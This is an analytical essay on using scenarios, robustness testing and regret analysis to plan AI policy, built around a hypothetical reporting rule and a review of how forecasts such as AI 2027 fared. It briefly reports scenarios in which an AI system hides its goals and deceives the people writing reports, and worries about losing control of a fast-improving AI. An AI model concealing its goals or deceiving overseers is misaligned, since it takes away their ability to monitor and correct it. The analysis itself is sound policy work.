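In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) quickly wrote a set of scenarios for government departments with very different jobs to share, to inform that year's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains that the team grouped 27 uncertainties into five, including capability, safety and global cooperation, and gave each one two extreme outcomes. The team called this an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to reach a manageable number of scenarios. It produced 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and interesting.

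The team deliberately left out any largely favourable future because it wanted scenarios that would stretch policymakers, and because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. This is sensible for finding the weak points of a plan but less suitable for deciding whether to intervene at all, since every future in the set looks bad without intervention.

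GO-Science published the new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It has six uncertainties, each scored from one to five, and a more hopeful scenario called Augmented Growth. The scenarios assume no new UK policy, so that departments can add their own, but they do include action by other governments. The team does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

GO-Science recommends taking a policy through all five scenarios. In each one, officials ask which features would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now. A UK reporting rule might run into the following problems:

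| Scenario | AI development by 2030 | Problem for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows after 2028. AI speeds up AI research but does not fully automate it. | Companies file reports that need no response. |
| Open Frontier | AI has similar abilities, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier. | Officials struggle to find everyone who should report. |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work. Allies share safety standards but cannot easily confirm who complies. | Officials cannot check figures from abroad. |
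| Transformation Economy | AI does much of AI research, with diminishing returns. Two US companies lead. | A high share no longer signals runaway progress, and the firms are foreign. |
| Take-Off | Automated research sets off rapid improvement. A US public-private partnership controls the best systems, one of which hides its goals. | The AI system deceives the people who write the report. |

Foreign developers cause trouble in most of these worlds, so an agreement to share reports with the US would be worth pursuing early. The share of code written by AI would be a bad basis for a rule, because AI writes nearly all code even in Slow Burn and the rule would give the same alarm there as in Take-Off.

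However, the stories stay the same whatever rule officials add, so officials have to imagine how companies would react. Departments can also leave out some futures when they adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed highly capable AI would exist because its main question was how the health system would use it. This kept the exercise focused, but nobody tested the department's plans against a future in which AI progress slows and expensive systems disappoint.

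### One dated story

A single story can include much more detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards, giving dates for events and figures for quantities such as computing power. For example, OpenBrain trains one system with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, through to an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story. In the first ending, the race between developers continues. A more hopeful branch, written afterwards from roughly the same premises, has them slow down. Each period depends on the one before, so a mistake about 2025 can affect everything after it.

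Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, so *AI 2027* is a forecast as well as a scenario. When it was published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers mistook the title for the date by which the group expected AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10 percent chance, 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance and 2029 a 12 percent chance, and spreads the remaining 43 percent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50 percent.

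The detail also makes the whole story unlikely. If a story has 20 turning points and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all 20 happen is about 12 percent. The writers acknowledge that their story is one of many possible futures.

Detailed scenarios are useful for testing policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next. The group found a flaw in one of its own plans this way. It wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. It then added an urgent programme to build that technology earlier in the story.

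A reporting rule would run into problems in the *AI 2027* scenario. At one point, an AI system called Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's research 50 times faster, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The House bill would give companies seven days to report, and in that time OpenBrain would do nearly a year's worth of research at the old speed. The Secretary of Commerce would then have to decide whether to shut Agent-4 down, which could hand the lead to the rival, or let it run, which could mean losing control of it. A rule that ends once a report is filed does not help with that choice.

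AI Futures also suggests asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium in the game theory sense, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company in the story could avoid reporting by putting a person nominally in charge of its AI systems, the writer has to explain why it doesn't. Companies and governments do sometimes act against their interests, but when they do so in the story, the writer should give the reason.

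The main danger of writing a detailed scenario is becoming attached to it. AI Futures notes that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and a detailed scenario makes events easy to imagine. The group recommends writing many different scenarios and looking for policies that work in most of them. But a long, careful scenario takes months to write, so few groups will write more than a handful. AI Futures' later *AI 2040: Plan A* starts from the course the group recommends, which brings it closer to backcasting.

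### Testing a policy against thousands of futures

Robust decision making gets around this limit by using a computer. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method at RAND in 2003. An analyst uses a model to test a policy in thousands of futures, each with a different mix of assumptions, without having to say how likely any of them is. The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common, changes the policy to deal with them, and tests it again. The process ends with scenarios that describe the conditions in which a policy fails.

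For example, officials could use a simple growth model of AI research to test a rule that requires one report a year. In the model, the first doubling of output takes *d* months, and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. They decide that the rule fails if, at any time in the next five years, output starts doubling in less than six months, because it would then more than quadruple between reports.

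If *k* is below 1, the doubling time takes roughly (*d* − 6) / (1 − *k*) months to fall to six months. The rule therefore fails if *k* is below about 1 − (*d* − 6) / 60. That limit is about 0.9 if the first doubling takes a year, 0.8 if it takes 18 months, and 0.7 if it takes two years.

An analyst with no opinion about the likely values of *d* and *k* can have a computer draw thousands of pairs at random and mark the ones where the rule fails. The rule fails when research starts fast and keeps speeding up. Officials could then require a report each time output doubles instead of every year, and test the new rule on the same pairs.

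The proportion of failures is not a probability, however, because it depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. If *d* ranges from six to 24 months and *k* from 0.5 to 1.3, the annual report fails in more than 40 percent of the draws. If *k* starts at 0.7 instead, it fails in about a quarter, though the analyst has learned nothing new about AI. The boundary between success and failure is the more useful result because it stays the same when the ranges change.

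Few policies come with a model this simple. In 2026 a group at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, applied the same principles to AI crises, using written scenarios and human judgement instead of a model. The group's paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), warns that a long list of scenarios can still be biased. It notes that 12 of the 15 US National Planning Scenarios concerned terrorism. Treating all 15 equally therefore gives terrorism 80 percent of the weight. Officials used those scenarios in the mid-2000s to work out which capabilities the country needed for emergencies, so the resulting list leaned towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

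Plans for the most likely threat can also get details wrong. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid-19.

They tried to choose their scenarios more systematically. They took four kinds of crisis, involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biology and cyberattacks, and chose three yes-or-no features for each. For loss of control, one feature was whether AI had already begun to improve itself. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination of features and ended up with 28. If several fitted, they kept the most severe.

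Next they listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. For each scenario they asked whether the capability would help, whether a government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how much it would achieve and how much harm it might do to others. Because they kept these judgements separate, officials with different priorities could use the same ratings. A cautious government might consider only capabilities that do no harm to others, while another might prepare only for the very worst cases.

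So far Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and made the ratings themselves. They offer the results as a demonstration. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every set of priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing the deployment of an AI system in 32 percent. All but one of the 13 capabilities usually needed advance preparation. This matters for reporting laws, which rely on the recipients of reports being able to act on them.

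Their own library is also skewed, since most of its scenarios resemble the British Take-Off scenario more than Slow Burn, and the preference for severe cases adds to the skew. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a different team would have chosen different features. Declaring the features in advance lets readers see the bias but does not remove it.

### A regret table for the reporting rule

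If officials have tested several policies but can't agree on how likely each future is, they can compare the policies by regret, which is how much more a policy costs in a given future than the best available policy for that future would have. Under the min-max regret rule, they choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Economists have applied this rule to climate policy, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes.

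Suppose a government can do nothing, require companies to report when AI does most of their AI research, or require them to get a licence before letting AI do most of it. The table gives the total cost to society of each policy in three worlds, with regrets in brackets. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Rapid self-improvement | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
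| No rule | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Reporting | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Licensing | 40 (40) | 25 (15) | 30 (0) | 40 |

In the plateau scenario, AI progress stalls and any rule is a waste, so the best policy is to have no rule. Licensing costs 40 there, so its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy, is also 40. In the scenario of rapid self-improvement, licensing is best and having no rule has a regret of 70. Reporting is seldom the best policy, but its worst regret is 30, the lowest of the three.

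A government that judges each policy only by its worst cost would instead choose licensing, which never costs more than 40, over reporting, which can cost 60. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* criticizes this approach, called the max-min rule, because it can be too cautious.

Now suppose someone adds a scenario in which companies send in false reports. Officials believe the figures and relax while AI research speeds up, so the reporting rule is worse than having no rule.

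| Policy | Firms misreport | Worst regret in all four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 (10) | 70 |
| Reporting | 110 (60) | 60 |
| Licensing | 50 (0) | 40 |

Licensing now ranks first, with a worst regret of 40 against 60 for reporting, although none of the numbers in the first table has changed. The ranking depends on which worlds the group includes. A group that never thought of misreporting would have recommended reporting just as confidently.

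Officials can ask how bad or how likely misreporting would have to be to change their minds. With these figures, reporting has the smaller worst regret as long as its cost under misreporting is below 90. If the three original worlds are equally likely, licensing has the lower average cost once the chance of misreporting is above 10 percent. Officials then need to judge only whether the chance is above or below 10 percent, which doesn't require a precise forecast.

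They might also improve the losing policy by adding independent audits to reporting. Suppose this would cost 10 in a plateau, 15 with steady progress, 45 with rapid self-improvement and 55 if firms try to misreport. Its worst regret would be 15, well below that of licensing. But audits might not achieve this, because auditors who can't follow research done mostly by AI might miss false figures. That possibility would be a fifth world to test the policies against.

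### Scenarios written by machines

Language models can draft scenarios in minutes, so they could help planners consider more of them. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used GPT-4 to write short stories about harm from AI in news and media. They then gave the model the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about some uses of AI, and had it rewrite each story as if the law were in force. After the researchers removed unsuitable stories, 234 people rated the rest. The raters thought the law would help with harms to jobs and well-being, but do little about security or divisions in society.

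This method measures how people respond to two versions of a story, both written by the model. If GPT-4 assumed that companies would obey the law, its story would show less harm whether or not the law reduced harm in practice. The method is cheap enough for officials to use early, to find which parts of a draft need a closer look, but it provides only weak evidence that a law works.

The model also repeated the same ideas. When the researchers asked for stories about harm to well-being in general, nine out of ten dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. The stories became more varied only after the researchers, two of whom had earlier compiled a list of 50 specific harms with a colleague from stories written by people, gave the model that list. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may produce more varied stories, but asking for each item by name is an easy precaution.

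Abdelwahed and colleagues say that scenarios from language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves or include invented facts. Their own program, Polyscene, searches through chains of events using rules that people write in advance. In one test, the researchers gave it six countries and their relations on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or at peace, which makes 32,768 possible combinations. The program looked for every combination of wars that could come about within five events and found eight. Three wars broke out among these countries in the following five years, and each appeared at the end of one of the scenarios.

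This is a better record than most workshops could achieve, though the researchers built the test after the wars had started, and hindsight may have influenced their choice of countries and events. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. Abdelwahed and colleagues can rerun the program whenever conditions change, which few organisations can afford to do with a workshop. But it can only combine the kinds of event its users have defined. For example, companies would misreport in its scenarios only if a user had already listed misreporting as something a company can do.

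## What AI scenarios have got right and wrong

Polyscene was tested on wars that had already begun. *AI 2027* was riskier because it gave dates and figures for a future nobody had seen. The story was published in April 2025, and enough time has now passed to check its forecasts. Its writers graded them in February and August 2026. In November, an outside estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the story's central variable, was far above what they had forecast.

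### How the *AI 2027* team graded itself

According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. The group scored each numerical prediction by comparing actual growth with predicted growth, so a quantity that grew as fast as predicted scores 1 and one that grew half as fast scores 0.5.

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work) during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65 percent speed, those 21 months become 32, so this period would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The team then moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

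| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The last row matters most for policy. If one company is well ahead, a government can concentrate on that company, which has time to slow down for a safety check. If the lead is two months or less, a reporting rule has to cover several companies from its first day, and none of them can pause alone without being overtaken.

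The team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. As in the story, coding agents took off in 2025, while general assistants that order food or fill in spreadsheets struggled to find users. Some of these predictions were easy, and the team admits that one long passage on how companies train their models was already true at publication.

The grades depend on the team's own choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power. To keep these from dominating, the team averaged by category and got between 58 and 66 percent. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The original graph of the length of coding tasks AI can complete also contained an error. Progress was 66 percent as fast as the published curve predicted, but 104 percent as fast as the corrected curve predicted.

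Averages also hide errors in opposite directions. A discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts focused on a score of 80 percent for company finances. A member of the team explained that the score combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which had moved at 44 percent of the predicted speed. Valuation has since caught up.

The August grade was higher. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed, and used 75 percent as their working figure. But they had dropped the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. That makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means the rise from 65 to 75 percent partly reflects a change in what they measured.

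*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment written that September, was more favorable still. It estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario, because nearly everything the scenario had placed in August had happened by the end of September. The check was early and covered the easiest predictions.

The August update is more candid about the story's political predictions. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The team thinks this has not happened, because it would have heard. In the story, the leading company is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says Anthropic and OpenAI do not meet that standard, since they are not yet secure against their own AI agents. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which did not rise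 at all in the survey the team had chosen. The story did well on the gap between Chinese and American models, putting it at about six months when the measured gap was four.

Some dangers arrived earlier than they do in the scenario "AI 2027". In that scenario, Agent-2 is the first system that could do serious damage as a hacker, in early 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before that.

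A score below 100 percent also doesn't mean the scenario failed. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, one of the writers called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he thought about four futures in five would be slower. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been a nuisance. On that view, the writers should have expected a score of about 65 or 75 percent.

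### METR's estimate in November

*AI 2027* had looked weakest on how much AI would contribute to AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, which made overall progress look behind the scenario's schedule. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

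On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that pointed the other way. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing around 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

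METR's public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

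The extra speed is 0.9, and 80 percent of it is 0.72, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a figure that surprised forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

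The figure of 1.7 covers all progress, including gains from using more computing power, while the story's figure of 1.9 by the end of 2026 covers only research on software. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software is only one input, so doubling overall progress through software requires software progress at 2.5 to 3 times its old speed. In the same proportions, an overall figure of 1.7 means software progress at 2 to 2.4 times its old speed, already above the story's figure for the end of the year.

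Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, takes the calculation further. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and researchers' labour matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires speeding up labour four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she suggests a labour speed-up of about ten times by now. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

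### How firm is the estimate?

Much depends on a report that outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80 percent. METR's estimates of the acceleration from the public data range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the scores, and it got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4: earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. If AI accounted for the same 80 percent of a 1.4 acceleration, its own contribution would be about 1.3. That is the top of the range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

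*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the best case against crediting AI with 80 percent of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more machines to test ideas on. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore expects computing power for experiments and AI assistance to matter about equally. If AI gets half the credit for the extra 0.9, its contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.45.

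He also doubts the staff polls. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic would sooner dismiss 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their team's computing power, to keep current models instead of an older one. Tadepalli converts that into a labour speed-up of only 1.3. The two companies may differ, and OpenAI compared current models with an older one rather than with no AI, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide to base a forecast on either poll.

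Still, the estimate would matter even if it were only half right. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Two weeks later, METR's capability team added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

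The episode also tested how a reporting threshold might work. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises it as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. From METR's report, she concludes that Anthropic has crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra and Anthropic gave these different answers in the same week, even though the definition was fairly careful and outsiders with unusual access had tested it. A law that requires a report at such a threshold would have to name who decides whether it has been met.

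### Why a feedback variable is hard to grade

In nine months the team went from rating AI's help with research as one of the slowest variables in the scenario to finding it five months ahead of schedule. Part of the change comes from how the team measured it. In February the team relied on estimates of how much faster people worked with AI, and in November on test scores and METR's judgement of what caused them. But AI's help with research speeds up its own growth, so it would shift in this way even with perfect measurement.

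The August update subtracts one from the coding speed-up to get the part that AI adds, and treats that part as doubling at a steady rate. Speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.4 are therefore one doubling apart, since AI adds 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, a scenario that gave 1.4 when the true figure was 1.2 would be only five months early, even though AI's contribution was half the scenario's figure. Surveys of busy programmers can hardly detect the difference between the two speed-ups.

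The doubling time causes larger errors later in the forecast. Kokotajlo's median was a speed-up of two in August 2026, and he took 20 as the level at which AI fully automates coding. With a doubling time of five months, AI reaches that level in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested 3.5 months, which brings the date forward to about November 2027. Nobody had strong evidence for one doubling time over the other, and Kokotajlo chose the longer one partly out of deference to colleagues' intuitions.

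The team's forecasts moved accordingly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November all the update's writers thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

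In August, the team slowed the story to 75 percent speed, which put full coding automation in mid-2027. If the November forecast is right, this crude method came much closer than Lifland's considered judgement. The only evidence so far is that the two forecasts agree.

An official who read the February grades could reasonably have concluded that self-accelerating research was the least urgent part. Averaging its score with those for revenue and computing power was even more misleading. Those two grow fairly steadily, so a low score for them does mean there is more time. Self-accelerating research feeds on itself, so a low early score leaves its timing almost as uncertain as before. This is another reason for a reporting rule to track how fast AI's contribution is growing as well as how large it is.

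### The plateau and the other branches

Most scenario sets give no probabilities, so a scenario isn't wrong merely because it didn't happen. A fairer test is whether any scenario in the set resembles what happened, and whether planners who prepared for the whole set would have been ready.

CFG's Plateau branch is the easiest to check because it gives dates. In this branch of *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), companies run out of good training data. By late 2026 progress has levelled off, investors have lost enthusiasm, and an American recession looks overwhelmingly likely. The leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run.

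Almost the opposite happened. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Investment has exceeded even optimistic projections.

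In the branch, companies keep training larger models and get little for the effort, which is not what happened in 2025. By the AI Futures Project's uncertain estimate, no leading company trained a model that year with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, yet abilities rose quickly. The CFG analysts had assumed that progress depended on large training runs, but companies found another way to improve their models. The analysts did foresee that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. A plateau could still come, and some researchers have argued that the data on the length of tasks AI can complete fit a levelling-off as well as continued growth.

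Big AI, the next branch, is closer to late 2026. Its agents are highly capable but still need human oversight, and a handful of American companies dominate. But it also has these companies closing off their best open models under pressure from investors and the threat of lawsuits. In reality, Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones.

CFG's yes-or-no questions also cause trouble here. Its test for automated research is a threefold speed-up of the whole process. METR's figure of 1.9 for overall progress falls well short of that, but Cotra's estimate of up to three for software research comes very close to meeting it. An analyst could therefore use the same evidence to place the world in either of two branches, depending on which part of research they count.

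A set of scenarios stays useful longer when it covers a wider range of futures. Korinek's three scenarios, from 2023, run from business as usual to AGI in about five years. Late 2026 looks most like the fastest, and a ministry that had tested its pension plans against all three would have had no reason to discard any of that work. The drawback is that few policies suit all three scenarios, because they differ so much.

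Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, took more risk. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. By the middle of 2026, three of his eight main predictions were on track:

- AI outperforms college graduates on much knowledge work.
- Computing power and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make a tenfold gain.
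- Investment climbs towards a trillion dollars.

Two more predictions were still open: AGI by 2027 and a formal American government project to build it. It was too early to judge the other two: an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and a decisive military advantage from superintelligence in the 2030s.

One of Aschenbrenner's predictions has failed. He expected open models to fade as companies kept their algorithms secret, which would give the United States a lasting lead. The very best models are still proprietary, but his advice to guard those secrets like weapons is less convincing if rivals can release something similar within six months.

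These mistakes resemble those in *AI 2027*. Both scenarios did well on quantities that follow from spending and engineering, and worse on how companies and governments would behave. They predicted a clear leader, a lasting secret, or a Chinese state that brings its laboratories together. A scenario on the reporting question would probably make the same kind of mistake, because the rule's success depends mostly on behaviour.

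### How ordinary forecasts did

Scenarios can be compared with forecasts by people who estimated numbers without writing a story. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
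| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming problems | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
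| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where the table has two starting values, the second comes from o3, an OpenAI model announced while the survey was open. The forecasts were good on test scores but poor on revenue. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's baseline was months out of date. Epoch AI calculated that even an up-to-date baseline and the fastest growth rate people commonly used, tripling in a year, would have given only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

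The respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had reasoned that models would not invent truly new weapons. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and they wrongly expected models to fall short of that too.

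Most of these people worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this sooner scored about the same as those who expected it later, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

*AI 2027* forecast revenue more accurately than the survey did, but both overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. *AI 2027* had an advantage on revenue because it was published several months later, when 2025 was already under way.

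Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a chief executive promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

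Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was also too low. He predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent in September. Within weeks of making software forecasts on 14 January, Cotra found them much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

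Which forecasters look accurate depends partly on when their forecasts are reviewed. In February 2026 *AI 2027* seemed too bold, and by November some of its critics seemed too cautious. The 18 months Todd reviewed happened to be a period of fast progress. If progress had stalled this summer, superforecasters would have looked more accurate than company leaders, who have commercial reasons to promise a lot in any year. Todd's finding is good evidence that cautious forecasters have recently adjusted too slowly, but weaker evidence that bold forecasters are more skilled.

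### Do scenarios improve decisions?

A scenario can prepare people well even if it is inaccurate, and people can ignore an accurate one. Advocates of scenario planning usually cite Shell. In the popular account, its managers had already thought through an oil shock before the one in 1973, reacted faster than their rivals, and took Shell from among the weakest of the seven big oil companies to among the strongest.

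How much of this the scenarios caused is disputed. By Wack's own account, which is friendly to the method, the planners expected the shock in 1975, and at most a third of the critical decision centres acted on their work. There is also no comparison group. One of the seven companies had to gain the most from the shock, whatever its planners had done in 1972, and Shell differed from the others in more than its planning. Companies also have little reason to publish accounts of scenarios that misled them. The story shows that planners can see a structural problem early, which is useful, but it can't show how much money or trouble that saved.

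Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting experts' political predictions, found that scenario exercises could distort experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described exercises on questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. Experts who worked through many detailed possibilities raised their estimates for too many of them, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

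The same thing could easily happen with the reporting question. Suppose an official gives a 20 percent chance that AI will do most of one company's research within a year. In a workshop, the official then considers four routes to that result one at a time and gives them 10, 8, 7 and 5 percent. The total is now 30 percent, though nobody has produced new evidence. A simple remedy is for the group to spend as long on the ways it would not happen, and then check that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100 percent.

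People have mostly underestimated AI progress, so a 2025 workshop that inflated participants' estimates through this bias would have made them more accurate by accident. That is no reason to rely on the bias, which would raise estimates just as readily if progress plateaued.

Experiments suggest that scenarios can also counter overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, reported in 1993 that people tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios. He thought one bias was offsetting another, with the pull of a vivid story countering people's habit of trusting their first guess too much. The pandemic experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues qualifies that result, because changing the wording of the request affected how far people stretched their thinking, but giving them a richer diagram of causes did not.

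These experiments measure beliefs, because the consequences of a strategic decision take years to appear and have many causes. Officials could run a more direct test on the reporting question within a month. They would randomly assign civil servants to receive either scenarios or a plain briefing with the same facts, then ask everyone to draft a rule. Reviewers who did not know which group had written each draft could count the loopholes a company might use and check whether the rule would still work if AI research doubled in speed. Even finding no difference would be useful, because departments spend so much staff time on workshops.

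Without such tests, a sensible use of scenarios is to check how far a plan depends on one of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of superhuman AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report. He recommends preparing both for rapid change next year and for its not arriving, and he calls a plan bad if it works in only one of those cases. A reporting rule that needs two years of preparation would come too late if rapid change arrived next year, while one that expires at the end of 2027, on the assumption that everything will be decided by then, would lapse too soon if it did not.

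## Backcasting from a wanted future

To find out whether a reporting rule would come too late, officials can pick the date when it has to work and count backwards. Backcasting applies this method to a whole future, starting from the future planners want and working back to the present.

### Robinson's method

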